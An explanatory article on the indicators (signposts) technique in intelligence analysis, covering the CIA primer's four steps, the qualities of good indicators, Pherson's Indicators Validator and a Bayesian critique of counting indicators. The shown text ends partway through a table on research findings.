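# The indicators technique in intelligence analysis handbooks and military red-team doctrine

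## The indicators list and its four steps in the CIA primer

An indicators list is a set of observable events that an analyst writes down in advance and then checks periodically to see which of several possible accounts of a situation is coming true. Suppose a country has moved troops towards its neighbour's border, and an analyst must judge whether it is preparing an invasion or holding an exercise. The analyst writes two lists before further reports arrive. The invasion list might contain the recall of reservists, field hospitals near the front and ammunition leaving the depots. The exercise list might contain an announced end date, invitations to foreign observers and units that return to barracks on schedule. Every few days, the analyst marks which events on each list have happened.

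Each entry on such a list is an indicator, which is an event, action or trend that one would expect to observe if a given hypothesis or scenario were true. A hypothesis is a proposed explanation of what is happening or answer to an intelligence question. A scenario is a description of how a situation could develop.

Indicators lists are among the methods that intelligence agencies call structured analytic techniques. These are written, step-by-step procedures that let others see and check an analyst's reasoning. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, and Randolph Pherson, who runs a training firm for analysts, wrote the best-known textbook on them. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces passages from the textbook that contrast the techniques with ordinary expert judgment, in which the reasoning stays in one person's head until a draft report appears.

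According to Artner, Girven and Bruce's RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, US agencies turned to these methods in large numbers after their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In May 2004 the CIA took its analysts and their managers off normal work for a mandatory half-day session on the craft of analysis. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of the same year obliges analysts to use structured techniques, according to the thesis *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. If so, the Act must have used another name, since Heuer and Pherson date the intelligence community's first use of the term "structured analytic techniques" to 2005. They trace the idea to the 1980s, when Jack Davis, a teacher of intelligence analysis, began writing about "alternative analysis".

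The agencies hoped to counter known faults of judgment, such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already thinks. Their case for the techniques rested mostly on plausibility. Heuer and Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it was designed to address a proven fault in human thinking and appears to work. Artner and colleagues, who interviewed managers and methodologists in 2014, found no agency that routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few experiments they listed covered methods such as structured hypothesis testing and scenario writing, and gave mixed results; none tested an indicators list. Responding to presentations that urged wider use of the techniques, the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) had already said that agencies should judge every method by its performance in conditions as close as possible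 to an analyst's own.

### The texts and their forerunners

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* gives the short official statement of the indicators technique in one entry. The CIA published this handbook of twelve techniques in 2009 and credits it only to an analyst in its Directorate of Intelligence. Some version of it was in use earlier, since the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote a companion volume, also called *A Tradecraft Primer*, in 2008. In the foreword, the DIA attributes the original to the Sherman Kent School, where the CIA trains its analysts.

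Heuer and Pherson's textbook, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, is much larger. The first edition came out in 2010 with a core group of fifty techniques, and the reviewer for *Strategic Studies Quarterly* called it a "how-to" guide for the brain. The second edition, which the library catalogue WorldCat dates to 2015, extended beyond intelligence to business and law enforcement. Pherson became the first author with the third edition in 2019. That edition describes sixty-six techniques, nine of them new, according to the book site Literal.

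Analysts were watching checklists for signs of trouble long before any of these books appeared. According to The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*, the United States set up a National Indications Center in 1954 to keep lists of events that might precede a surprise attack. The CIA's *Monitoring of War Indicators* reports that the center's staff of 25 served a committee of senior officers who met weekly in quiet times and perhaps daily in a crisis. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* made a first attempt to quantify how patterns of indicators relate to different kinds of hostile action. Cynthia Grabo's *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972) has a chapter on indicator lists. All this work was meant to warn of war. The primer's 2009 entry extends the checklist to almost any development that takes time, and to several possible outcomes at once.

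### The entry "Indicators or Signposts of Change"

In its primer, the CIA also calls indicators "signposts." It describes the technique as periodically reviewing a list of observable events or trends, which helps an analyst track a target, spot trends early and warn of unexpected change. The CIA classes it as a diagnostic technique, one that makes assumptions and arguments explicit. Techniques outside this group either challenge a prevailing view or stimulate new ideas.

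Training courses also use a stricter definition. A slide in Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012) defines an indicator of some phenomenon X as a set of conditions or events "whose joint occurrence would be very unlikely without the occurrence of X". Under the CIA's definition, an indicator need only be an event that one would expect to see if the situation were developing. An event can easily meet this looser definition but fail the stricter one. For example, one would expect an army to cancel leave before an invasion, but also before a large exercise.

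Analysts can use the technique whenever they have to follow a situation over time. The CIA's examples are economic reform, military modernisation, political instability and democratisation. The CIA also recommends the list to support other techniques, when an analyst is waiting to see whether evidence mounts for a particular hypothesis or for an event that seemed improbable. The Defense Intelligence Agency adds that analysts who work on one subject for years may miss the significance of incremental changes, and that a list of indicators reduces this risk.

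The CIA estimates that drawing up the list takes from a few hours to several days, spent identifying the variables that matter. Many analysts consider structured techniques in general too slow for work on short deadlines, a complaint that Artner and colleagues heard in nearly all their interviews. Advocates answer that the early effort saves time later in editing a paper and coordinating it with other offices. But someone must keep checking an indicators list for months or years after it is drawn up, and the CIA's estimate doesn't include that work.

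The first benefit the CIA claims is an objective baseline for tracking events. The baseline still depends on judgment, because an analyst chooses the indicators and decides whether each has changed. But the analyst chooses them before seeing the evidence, and so cannot quietly change the standard afterwards. *Estimating State Instability* (Margolis 2012), an article in the CIA's journal, goes further by defining each score on a scale, so that analysts who disagree about a score know what they disagree about. On the legitimacy of a government, for instance, a score of 5 means that appeals to narrow religious or ethnic issues find a limited audience, and a score of 3 means that such grievances strain the social order.

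The CIA also expects the list to show readers the analyst's reasoning. To put an event on the list, an analyst must have some idea why it would occur, and readers can then examine that idea. A policymaker who receives the list with the finished paper can follow developments without waiting for the next paper. The evidence that structured techniques make reasoning clearer is thin and mixed. When Artner and colleagues read a small sample of finished intelligence papers, those that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, but the logic behind a technique was not always clear to the reader.

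The last benefit is that an indicators list should make disputes between colleagues less personal. When views on an issue divide sharply, the CIA suggests that both sides first agree on what they would expect to see, and then argue about whether they are seeing it. Heuer and Pherson report that analysts have experienced the same effect with structured methods generally. The benefit depends on the two sides being able to agree on a list, which is hardest when they disagree about how the country in question works.

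### The four steps

The analyst begins with a set of competing hypotheses or scenarios. These have to come before the indicators, because an analyst who starts from a single expected outcome will tend to collect only signs of that outcome. The CIA primer does not specify how many scenarios to use or require that they cover every possibility. If the set omits what actually happens, no indicator will point to it.

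Next, the analyst writes a separate list for each hypothesis or scenario of the activities, statements or events that one would expect if it were true. Statements are useful because what leaders announce, or stop announcing, is often easier to observe than what their armies do. A drawback of writing the lists separately is that the same event can belong on two of them, and nothing in this step requires the analyst to compare the lists and notice the overlap. For example, the National Research Council points out in its discussion of another technique that a government may recall its diplomats or put its forces on alert because it intends hostilities or because it hopes to prevent them.

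At this point the CIA gives analysts the option of keeping two lists for each scenario, one of signs that the development is emerging and one of signs that it is not. The entry recommends this especially for "What If?" analysis, in which the analyst imagines that an unexpected event has already happened and works out how it could have come about. There the negative list helps to make the case that the event is unlikely. The negative list is also useful more generally, because the absence of an indicator of invasion may mean that no invasion is coming, or only that nobody was in a position to see the indicator. A sign on the negative list, such as troops handing back their ammunition, is something the analyst can observe and report.

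The third step is to review and update the lists regularly to see which indicators are changing. The CIA prescribes no interval. A sensible one depends on the subject, such as days for a military crisis or perhaps a quarter of a year for the decline of a government. "Update" could mean entering new observations or revising the list itself. Revision is sometimes unavoidable, as when an unforeseen actor appears. But an indicator added after the event did not predict it, so a careful analyst would record the date of every addition.

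Finally, the analyst identifies the most likely or most correct hypothesis or scenario by counting the changed indicators. The entry gives no weights, so an event that would be very surprising under all but one scenario counts as much as an event that would be unsurprising under all of them.

### The political-instability matrix

The CIA primer illustrates the technique with a matrix for tracking political instability in a country. The rows list about 25 indicators in five groups: government capacity, regime legitimacy, opposition activity, economic factors and environmental issues. The capacity indicators include leadership quality, internal security and the delivery of basic services. Those for legitimacy include perceived corruption and human rights violations, and the economic ones include capital flight and income inequality. The columns are the quarters of 1999 and 2000. Each quarter,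 the analyst rates the level of concern for every indicator, so each row shows whether that indicator is improving or worsening.

Çencen, Kocamanoğlu and Berk, in *Structured Intelligence Analysis Techniques* (2022), filled in the matrix with their own ratings for an imaginary State A. They used nineteen of the indicators, leaving out those in the opposition group, and scored each from 1 (negligible concern) to 5 (serious concern) over seven quarters. Concern about the government's response to popular demands rises from 2 to 5. From the first quarter to the last, fourteen ratings rise, four end where they began, and the one for perceived corruption falls.

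An analyst who applied the CIA's final step to these figures would report fourteen indicators that had changed for the worse. These would include the openness of trade, which slipped from 3 to 4, but not the weakness of civil society, which scored 5, the worst possible score, at both the start and end of the period. Because the primer's wording directs attention to change, an analyst could overlook unchanged conditions that put a country in grave danger.

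The matrix also tracks only one outcome, instability, so there is no other list to compare it with, whereas the four steps call for competing hypotheses with a separate list for each. To follow its own procedure, the CIA would have needed at least a second matrix of what to expect if the government were withstanding its troubles, and it might well have needed several for instability itself. Margolis, who counts the CIA's indicators among the existing methods for assessing unstable states, objects that such methods estimate how likely a crisis is, and perhaps how it will begin, but go no further. Governments could not have learned from a general warning about Libya in early 2011 whether to prepare for repression, a coup or a civil war.

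His own method separates three kinds of crisis. In a crisis of authority the state cannot enforce its rule, in a crisis of resilience it cannot adapt, and in a crisis of legitimacy society concludes that the regime has lost the right to govern. These would work quite well as the competing scenarios that the example lacks, and an analyst could reuse several of the CIA's rows for them unchanged.

The CIA adds trigger mechanisms below the slow-moving indicators. These are sudden events that could set off a crisis in an already vulnerable country. Triggers are hard to list in advance. Margolis points out that nobody had reason to expect that removing fuel subsidies would lead to protests in Burma in 2007, or that one street vendor's self-immolation would lead to a national crisis in Tunisia. He also argues that a trigger's likelihood and effect depend on the trends around it. Police corruption,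 for example, makes a confrontation more likely to grow into a protest and makes that protest larger. If he is right, an analyst cannot simply add triggers to the count of indicators, because the importance of each trigger depends on the other indicators. Margolis finds that methods of this type provide no logic for combining trends and triggers into a judgment about the future, and neither do the CIA's four steps.

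## What makes a good indicator

In the CIA's four steps, an analyst lists the events expected under each scenario, but the steps include no criteria for telling a good indicator from a poor one. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012) has none either. It comes from the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies and is meant for red teams, groups that challenge their own organisation's plans and assumptions. Its entry on indicators follows the CIA's so closely that the handbook still refers to itself as "this primer".

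According to the first edition of Heuer and Pherson's textbook, excerpted in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, a good indicator is observable and collectible, valid, reliable, stable and unique. The slides from Pherson Associates' 2012 webinar, *Indicators*, list the same five qualities without defining them, so the definitions below come from the first edition.

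### The five qualities

An indicator is observable and collectible if analysts can reasonably expect a reliable source to see and report it whenever it occurs, for as long as they need to follow it. A field hospital near the border qualifies because satellites can photograph it week after week. A president's private decision to invade would be the best possible evidence, but analysts can't reasonably expect a source to report it. Analysts often have to trade this quality against others. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a business-intelligence consultancy, gives trainees four imaginary indicators scored on five-point scales. One scores 5 for pointing to a single future and 5 for appearing more than six months ahead, but only 1 for observability, because hardly anyone has the information.

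To be valid, an indicator must be clearly relevant to the outcome, measure the right thing accurately, and be inconsistent with at least some of the other possible outcomes. Blood supplies arriving at the front are a valid indicator of war, since an army needs them for casualties but has little use for them in an exercise. Hostile newspaper editorials would not be valid if the same newspapers had been just as hostile in peacetime, which an analyst can check by reviewing past cases. An article in HSToday criticizes analysts for skipping this check and presenting merely suspicious activity to their customers as a known precursor. The CIA's training aid *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) recommends monitoring what foreign leaders say for signs that they are losing patience. Those signs also need to be checked against past cases.

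A reliable indicator is one that different people, using comparable methods, would record in the same way. "At least three field hospitals within 50 kilometres of the border" meets this standard. One of Pherson Associates' seven signs of terrorist activity, "suspicious people who do not belong", does not, because the answer depends on the observer. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, describes how researchers check reliability by having more than one person rate the same behaviour and comparing the ratings. Heuer and Pherson suggest six ways of making an indicators list more credible, including rating scales and written definitions, but not a trial with two raters.

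An indicator can be reliable without being valid, though the two are easily confused. Two observers counting the lit windows of a defence ministry at midnight might agree every time, but the count would not help them predict war if the lights were on for the cleaners. Ratings of an army's morale may be valid but unreliable if the experts who make them are roughly right on average but disagree widely with one another. A change in the rating might then mean only that a different expert was on duty.

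An indicator is stable if it stays useful long enough for analysts to compare one period with another. The price of bread in the capital qualifies if someone can record it every month in the same markets. An official inflation rate is reliable, because every analyst reads the same published number, but it is not stable if the government keeps changing the basket of goods used to calculate it. Heuer and Pherson add under the same heading that an indicator should ideally appear early enough for people to react. Timeliness is a separate quality, because a count of tanks already across the border could stay comparable for years but would come too late to warn anyone. Proactive Worldwide scores timeliness on its own, from 1 for information that appears less than a week before the event to 5 for more than six months.

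Lastly, a unique indicator measures only one thing and, in combination with other indicators, points only to the phenomenon under study. The recall of reservists meets the first half of this definition. "Political and economic decline" fails it, because a worse reading could mean either kind of decline. The second half is much harder to satisfy. It overlaps with validity, but the combined indicators must be inconsistent with all of the alternatives, not just some of them as a valid indicator must be.

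### Measured and descriptive indicators

Some indicators are numbers and others are descriptions of what somebody saw. Pherson Associates considers numerical indicators more objective. Its example is a graph of a country's foreign reserves from 1992 to 1995, with a line marking the warning threshold. Heuer and Pherson recommend setting such thresholds in advance, so analysts are less able to explain away each small change.

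But much of what matters in politics and war has no natural unit, so analysts also need descriptive indicators. Pherson Associates accepts these if the analyst defines them tangibly, and gives a five-level scale for an insurgency's presence in a country. At the lowest level, nearly all the fighters stay abroad except for cross-border raids, and they have no safe havens in the country. At the middle level, more than half of them operate inside the country for months at a time and have some temporary havens, but they still depend on outside bases for food and medical care. At the highest level, nearly all the fighters and their headquarters are permanently inside. Two analysts with the same reports would probably choose the same level or neighbouring ones.

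A single vague word can cause as much trouble as a vague concept. Pherson Associates asks its trainees what "nervous" or "abnormal" means but does not answer, and its own list of signs of a drug laboratory includes "abnormal use of electricity and water". To fix this, an analyst has to specify what to measure, what to compare it with and how big a difference counts. "Abnormal use of electricity" could become "a monthly bill more than double the same household's average for that month over the past three years". At a checkpoint, "nervous" could become "gave two different destinations when asked twice" or "turned back on seeing the officers".

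These rewrites make the indicator more reliable, but they can make it less valid. If the indicator is muddled destinations, a tired traveller may trigger it while a practised smuggler won't. *Monitoring Emerging Issues* (Hines, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) cites the sustainability researcher Spangenberg, who calls decision-makers' strong preference for numbers over descriptions "a fallacy of misplaced precision". It is probably better to define the description closely and replace it with a number only where the number still captures what the analyst cares about.

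### Why a set can be unique when its members are not

Few events occur under only one scenario. An article on the trade website Security Informed concedes that uniqueness is difficult to achieve but says it should be a goal. The ideal in drinking-water testing is even more demanding. The National Research Council's *Indicators for Waterborne Pathogens* (2004) reproduces criteria that Bonde proposed in 1966, under which an ideal indicator is present whenever the pathogens are present, and present only when they are an imminent danger. Heuer and Pherson's "unique" corresponds to the second condition, but none of their five qualities corresponds to the first. A public declaration of war, for example, points to war and to little else, but many invaders never make one, so an analyst who waited for it would often get no warning.

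Pherson Associates' stricter definition of an indicator requires a set of conditions to be very unlikely to occur together without the phenomenon, but doesn't require this of each condition alone. For example, the firm's list of signs that one gang dominates an area includes a fall in emergency calls about gangs, which could mean better policing, a truce or residents too frightened to ring. If nearly all the graffiti also comes from one gang, and merchants report paying protection money to that same gang, dominance becomes the most likely explanation.

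Indicators that are far from unique individually can be almost unique as a set. The drug-laboratory list includes noxious odours, exhaust fans running in cold weather, high electricity use, bulk purchases of acetone and parcels of chemicals. If each of these five signs occurred independently in one in ten ordinary houses, all five would occur together in only one in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

However, requiring all five signs would miss many real cases. If each sign appears at 80% of laboratories, again independently, all five appear at only 0.8⁵ of them, or 33%. Requiring any three of the five would catch 94% of laboratories but would also flag about 0.9% of ordinary houses, or about 86 innocent households in a town with 10,000 houses and one laboratory. Heuer and Pherson tell analysts to decide in advance which indicators or sets of indicators will trigger a report, but give no rule for choosing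 how many signs to require.

The signs are also probably not independent. People run fans to clear the smell of solvents, for example, and someone who restores furniture at home could have all five signs for innocent reasons. If one house in a thousand contained such a restorer, the town would have about ten innocent houses with all five signs, whereas multiplication predicts 0.1. The *Red Team Handbook* includes the underlying mistake, "neglect of a common cause", in its list of logical fallacies, but does not connect it with indicators. An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing signs whose innocent explanations are unrelated. Another sign on Pherson Associates' list, darkened or painted-over windows, would help here, since a furniture restorer has no reason to work in the dark.

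### Drawing up and checking a list

Pherson Associates begins by defining the question or hypothesis clearly. A small group of knowledgeable analysts then holds a structured brainstorming session and lists everything it would expect to see. The group works through several dimensions, such as political, social, technological, environmental, economic and military, so that it doesn't name only the obvious indicators. For an invasion, an economic indicator might be a central bank bringing its reserves home, and a social one might be schools near the border closing early. Proactive Worldwide adds that the group should discard nothing at this stage, and that the facilitator should place each idea on a rough timeline leading up to the event. The timeline makes it easy to see if all the indicators would appear in the last week.

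Past cases are another source of indicators. Pherson Associates suggests borrowing from lists for similar circumstances, and the CIA's training aid recommends looking for patterns in historical precedents. A senior analyst wrote the aid, having studied more than two dozen cases in which events since the start of the Second World War surprised the great powers. Such cases can suggest indicators but are poor for validating them. Even if the attacker cancelled leave before every surprise attack in the collection, the analyst would need to collect uneventful cases as well to learn how many armies cancelled leave and then did not attack.

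The group then examines the entries singly and together to see whether they are redundant, complement each other and cover the subject. The drug-laboratory list has two redundant entries, one for buying laboratory equipment and another for parcel deliveries of glassware and chemicals. A single order of flasks could satisfy both, so an analyst who later counts indicators, as the CIA recommends, could count it twice. Pherson Associates also has the group settle collection strategies and priorities at this point. The group should drop any entry for which nobody can collect information.

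### How a good list goes bad

Pherson Associates warns that narrow or outdated indicators can reinforce analysts' biases, encourage them to discard new evidence and lull their readers into complacency. Its general remedy, which Heuer and Pherson share, is to review periodically whether the indicators are still valid and relevant. This works well when the issue itself has changed. If an insurgency moves from the mountains into the cities, analysts can replace indicators about mountain camps with ones about urban bombings. But each replacement breaks the comparison over time that makes a stable indicator valuable, and neither text explains how to balance keeping indicators current against keeping them comparable. Analysts could track both the old and new indicators for a few months before dropping the old ones.

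Periodic review helps less when the original assumptions were wrong, because the reviewers may well still hold them. Heuer and Pherson describe a separate technique for this, the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down and question the assumptions behind their analysis. Pherson Associates mentions flawed assumptions as a reason indicator lists fail but does not recommend the check there. The check would be most useful before anyone draws up the list.

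Brainstorming across several dimensions makes a list of indicators somewhat less likely to be too narrow. The CIA's training aid goes further and tells analysts to scrutinise anomalies, since the first clues to an upheaval are often isolated and irregular. An event that is on nobody's list can then still get attention. Readers of the finished paper have less protection. A policymaker who sees that none of the listed events has happened may conclude that all is well, when the list left out the one that mattered. The only safeguard the texts give against this is to keep the list up to date.

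Targets can also learn which indicators analysts use, and adapt. A government that knows satellites are counting its field hospitals can put the beds in schools instead. The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion primer tells analysts to ask whether a target knows about overhead imagery and whether anyone is assessing the site with indicators that depend on it. These questions identify the indicators at risk, but the primer doesn't suggest replacements for those indicators. Analysts would do well to prefer events that the target can't avoid or can hide only with great difficulty, such as moving enough fuel for an armoured division. Heuer and Pherson's advice to include the list of indicators in the finished paper makes it easier for targets to adapt if the paper leaks.

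The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies warns that indicators may mislead analysts if an adversary fabricated some of the information behind them. For example, an army might feed a known spy the false claim that it would never attack without first recalling its reservists. Analysts who put the recall at the top of their list would then take its absence as a sign that no attack was coming.

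The handbook has a checklist for detecting deception. Analysts ask whether the opponent has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, whether deception would fit its past practice, whether it could manipulate their sources, and what they can learn from the evidence itself. They can also include deception as an explanation in an analysis of competing hypotheses, a matrix that sets each item of evidence against every explanation. Much of the checklist concerns the opponent's general ability to deceive, and for a capable rival state those answers will nearly always be yes. Analysts are then suspicious of the whole list of indicators but don't know which ones to remove. Heuer and Pherson recommend recording the sources behind each rating. If analysts also recorded which report first suggested each indicator, they could at least find the indicators that depend on a source they no longer trust.

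## The Indicators Validator and the test of diagnosticity

An analyst who writes a separate list for each scenario can easily include events, such as cancelled leave, that are almost as likely under another scenario. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* reproduces Heuer and Pherson's remark that analysts don't often ask whether an indicator would appear only in the scenario they assigned it to. Analysts using Pherson's Indicators Validator, a matrix method, ask this about every indicator before they start monitoring. They are assessing its diagnosticity, which is how well it distinguishes one scenario from the others. An indicator that is equally likely under every scenario has no diagnosticity.

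### Filling in the matrix

The analyst first writes the scenarios across the top of a grid. Pherson Associates tells trainees to make them mutually exclusive, so that no more than one can come true. This is hard to do, as the firm's own sample matrix shows. It has four scenarios for an attack by Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group: small arms and grenades at the Taj Hotel, small arms at several targets at once, suicide bombers at several targets, and hostage-taking at several targets. When the group attacked Mumbai in November 2008, gunmen struck several places, including the Taj, and took hostages, so three of the four scenarios each describe part of that attack.

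Next, the analyst lists the indicators for all the scenarios down the side. In each cell, they rate how likely the indicator is to appear if that scenario is emerging: highly likely, likely, could appear, unlikely or highly unlikely. Pherson Associates' trainees also ask whether the indicator is necessary or "just nice to have", and whether it is unique, either because it appears in only one scenario or because its presence would rule one out.

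The scenario for which the analyst first wrote an indicator is its home scenario. The second edition of Heuer and Pherson's textbook says that an indicator should be either highly likely or likely there. For analysts without the Validator software, it gives points for the indicator's rating in each of the other scenarios:

| Rating in another scenario | Points if highly likely at home | Points if likely at home |
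|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 0 | 0 |
| Likely | 1 | 0 |
| Could appear | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely | 4 | 3 |
| Highly unlikely | 6 | 5 |

The analyst adds up the points in each row and sorts the indicators by their totals. Suppose the analyst of the troops at the border adds a third scenario, coercion, in which the government masses its army only to extract concessions. With invented ratings, the sorted matrix might look like this:

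| Indicator (home scenario) | Invasion | Exercise | Coercion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood supplies reach the front (invasion) | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | 10 |
| Units return to barracks on schedule (exercise) | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Unlikely | 10 |
| Government publishes demands (coercion) | Could appear | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | 8 |
| Army recalls reservists (invasion) | Likely | Unlikely | Could appear | 4 |
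| Army cancels leave (invasion) | Highly likely | Likely | Highly likely | 1 |

Heuer and Pherson advise eliminating indicators with few or no "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings, so the analyst drops cancelled leave. The recall of reservists is borderline, and Heuer and Pherson let analysts decide where in the ranking to set the cutoff. The analyst then regroups the remaining indicators under their home scenarios. If a scenario has lost most of its indicators, the analyst thinks of new ones and rates them in the matrix too.

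Two indicators tie for first place, but one of them, the return to barracks, would come only at the end of the crisis. The points measure how well an indicator discriminates, so the analyst has to check separately whether it would appear in time and whether anyone could observe it.

Indicators can also have high totals even when none of them reliably separates a particular pair of scenarios. In this matrix, only the blood supplies strongly suggest invasion rather than coercion, and a government that wanted a convincing bluff might send them too. It would be sensible to check that at least one dependable indicator separates each pair of scenarios.

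Heuer and Pherson suggest that if analysts struggle to write separate indicator lists for two scenarios, the scenarios may be too similar and should be combined. This is good advice for two versions of slow economic decline. But an invasion and a bluff may look almost identical until the last day, and policymakers most need to know which one they face. Here the analyst would do better to keep both scenarios and tell readers that the available indicators can't separate them.

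### Diagnosticity as a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity. It is the probability of an observation under one scenario divided by its probability under another. If blood supplies reach the front before 90% of invasions and during 10% of exercises, their arrival has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of invasion. If armies cancel leave before 95% of invasions and 80% of exercises, the ratio is only about 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the observation does not help distinguish between the two scenarios.

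Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how to use the ratio:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

If invasion and exercise were equally likely to begin with, the blood supplies make the odds 9 to 1 in favour of invasion. But suppose this army has massed at this border fifty times and invaded once. The starting odds are then 49 to 1 in favour of an exercise, and the blood supplies reduce them only to about 5 to 1. An exercise is still more likely, even though the analyst has seen a very good indicator of invasion.

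Diagnosticity depends on both halves of the ratio, but Pherson Associates' stricter definition covers only the bottom half, by requiring that the conditions be very unlikely without the phenomenon. Snow in the capital in July would meet that requirement as an indicator of invasion, but it is no more likely with an invasion than without one, so it would not help an analyst judge whether one was coming.

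The textbook's points follow likelihood ratios fairly closely, although they look arbitrary. Suppose the five ratings stand for probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. An indicator that is highly likely in its home scenario then has a ratio of 9 against a scenario where it is highly unlikely, 3 where it is unlikely, 1.8 where it could appear and 1.3 where it is likely. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If a ratio of 9 scores six points on a logarithmic scale, the other three score 3.0, 1.6 and 0.7, compared with the textbook's 4, 2 and 1.

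The scheme overlooks evidence that is rare but decisive. Suppose spies obtain a signed attack order before 5% of invasions, and a false report of such an order turns up in one exercise in 2,000. Such a report is then 100 times as likely with an invasion as with an exercise, a far better ratio than any in the matrix. But it earns no points, because it isn't "likely" in its home scenario. The rule has a practical purpose, since an analyst who waited for such an order would miss 95% of invasions. The analyst could keep a second, short list of events that are strong evidence when they occur, and read almost nothing into their absence.

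### Why counting can pick the wrong scenario

In the last of the CIA's four steps, the analyst chooses a scenario by the number of indicators that have changed. Suppose scenarios A and B are initially equally likely. The analyst observes four indicators from A's list, each with a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.7 under B, and two from B's list, each with a probability of 0.6 under B and 0.1 under A. Counting the indicators favours A by 4 to 2.

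The likelihood ratios favour B instead. Each of A's indicators favours A by 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, and the four together favour it by 1.14⁴, or about 1.7. Each of B's indicators favours B by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and the two together by 36. Dividing 36 by 1.7 gives odds of about 21 to 1 for B, a probability of about 95%. A's four indicators provided little evidence for A because the analyst would probably have seen them even if B were true.

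This calculation assumes that the indicators are independent within each scenario, meaning that once we know which scenario is true, seeing one indicator doesn't make another more or less likely. If B's two indicators always occur together, the second adds no information, and the odds for B fall to 6 / 1.7, or about 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 78%. B is still more likely, but A is a serious possibility. If the indicators overlap only partly, the odds would usually fall between this figure and the original one.

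The Validator would have prevented the mistake in this example. A's four indicators are likely under both scenarios, so the analyst would have discarded them and counted two indicators for B and none for A. Discarding them would have lost little information, although ten independent indicators as weak as A's would together favour A by about 3.8 to 1.

Counting can still fail with indicators that survive the Validator. Suppose three indicators of A each have a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B, and one indicator of B has a probability of 0.9 under B and 0.05 under A. The analyst keeps all four because each is rated "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" under the alternative. If all four appear, the count favours A by 3 to 1, but the likelihood ratios, multiplied together, favour B by 18 to 8. Using the textbook's points as weights doesn't help, because A's indicators earn three points each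 and B's earns six, so the total still favours A by 9 to 6. The textbook uses the points only to rank indicators, and this example is a good reason not to use them for anything else.

Grouping indicators is a simple way to limit double counting. Pherson Associates mentions composite indicators, which combine several indicators into one index, with or without weights. *How Should Indicators be Found for Scenario Monitoring?* (He, 2013) sets out a seven-step process for building nested composites, so that companies can tell which of their planning scenarios is becoming more likely. An analyst who put B's two inseparable indicators into one composite would count them once. Grouping doesn't account for differences in strength between indicators. To do that, the analyst needs at least rough likelihood ratios.

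### When an expected indicator does not appear

A count of changed indicators also leaves out the ones that have not changed, although an analyst can sometimes learn more from an indicator's absence than from its presence. Suppose an indicator has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B. If it appears, it favours A by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. Its absence has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.8 under B, and so favours B by 8 to 1.

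It therefore helps to ask, as Pherson Associates' trainees do, whether an indicator is necessary to its scenario. If it is, its absence rules the scenario out once the time for it to appear has passed. The absence of field hospitals three weeks before a possible invasion is weak evidence of peace, because the army may still be planning to send them.

The analyst must also allow for unreported events. If sources notice the indicator only half the time it occurs, the chance of a report is 0.45 under A and 0.1 under B, and the chance of no report is 0.55 under A and 0.9 under B. The absence of a report then favours B by only about 1.6 to 1, instead of 8 to 1. An analyst should record both how likely the event is and how likely a report would be if it occurred. The Validator's ratings of whether an indicator will "appear" do not separate these two probabilities.

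### Objections to the Validator

Every rating in the matrix is somebody's opinion. The person who wrote an indicator is likely to rate it generously in its home scenario, because they have just thought of reasons it would occur there. Defenders can reply that an analyst who skips the matrix still relies on these opinions but leaves them unstated. If several analysts fill in the matrix separately, they can find the cells where they disagree most, and the textbook's second edition recommends discussing those. Often they will have pictured the scenario differently. The discussion makes the ratings more reliable but not necessarily more valid.

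The verbal ratings also have no defined probabilities. "Could appear" is true of anything possible. If one analyst uses "unlikely" for 30% and another for 5%, an indicator with a 90% probability in its home scenario has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the first analyst and 18 for the second, though their matrices look the same. Heuer and Pherson deliberately separate structured techniques from methods such as Bayesian inference, which use experts' numerical judgments and are usually taught in graduate school. They want techniques that analysts can use without a background in statistics. That is a fair reason not to require Bayes' theorem, but it doesn't justify leaving the five ratings undefined. A team could agree in a few minutes that "unlikely" means roughly 20% to 40%.

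Adding up points ignores the scenarios' starting odds and any dependence between indicators. Neither omission matters much when the analyst is only ranking indicators. An indicator's likelihood ratio is the same whatever the starting odds, though dependence can still do some harm. If the five highest-scoring indicators all depend on the same rail movement, a list of those five is much weaker than it looks. Both omissions become serious when the analyst judges which scenario is coming true. The Validator includes no procedure for that judgment, although its last step, in Pherson Associates' version, is to track the indicators "to see which scenario is evolving".

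The most serious objection is that the list of scenarios may omit what actually happens. A likelihood ratio compares only the scenarios on the list. In the example where the indicators favored B over A by 21 to 1, suppose nobody had thought of a scenario C, under which each of the six observed indicators had a probability of 0.9. Assuming independence again, the observations would be about six times as probable under C as under B. With equal starting odds, C would be much the best explanation, but the analyst would be confident in B. Adding a column headed "something else" doesn't solve this, because nobody can say how likely an indicator is under a scenario they haven't described. The Validator may make the problem worse, since an analyst might discard an indicator that fails to separate A from B but would have pointed to C.

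### What researchers have tested

Artner and colleagues looked for structured techniques in 63 finished US intelligence papers from three small samples. One sample came from the National Intelligence Council, whose assessments draw on all the US intelligence agencies.

| Sample | Papers | Papers with a structured technique | Papers with indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
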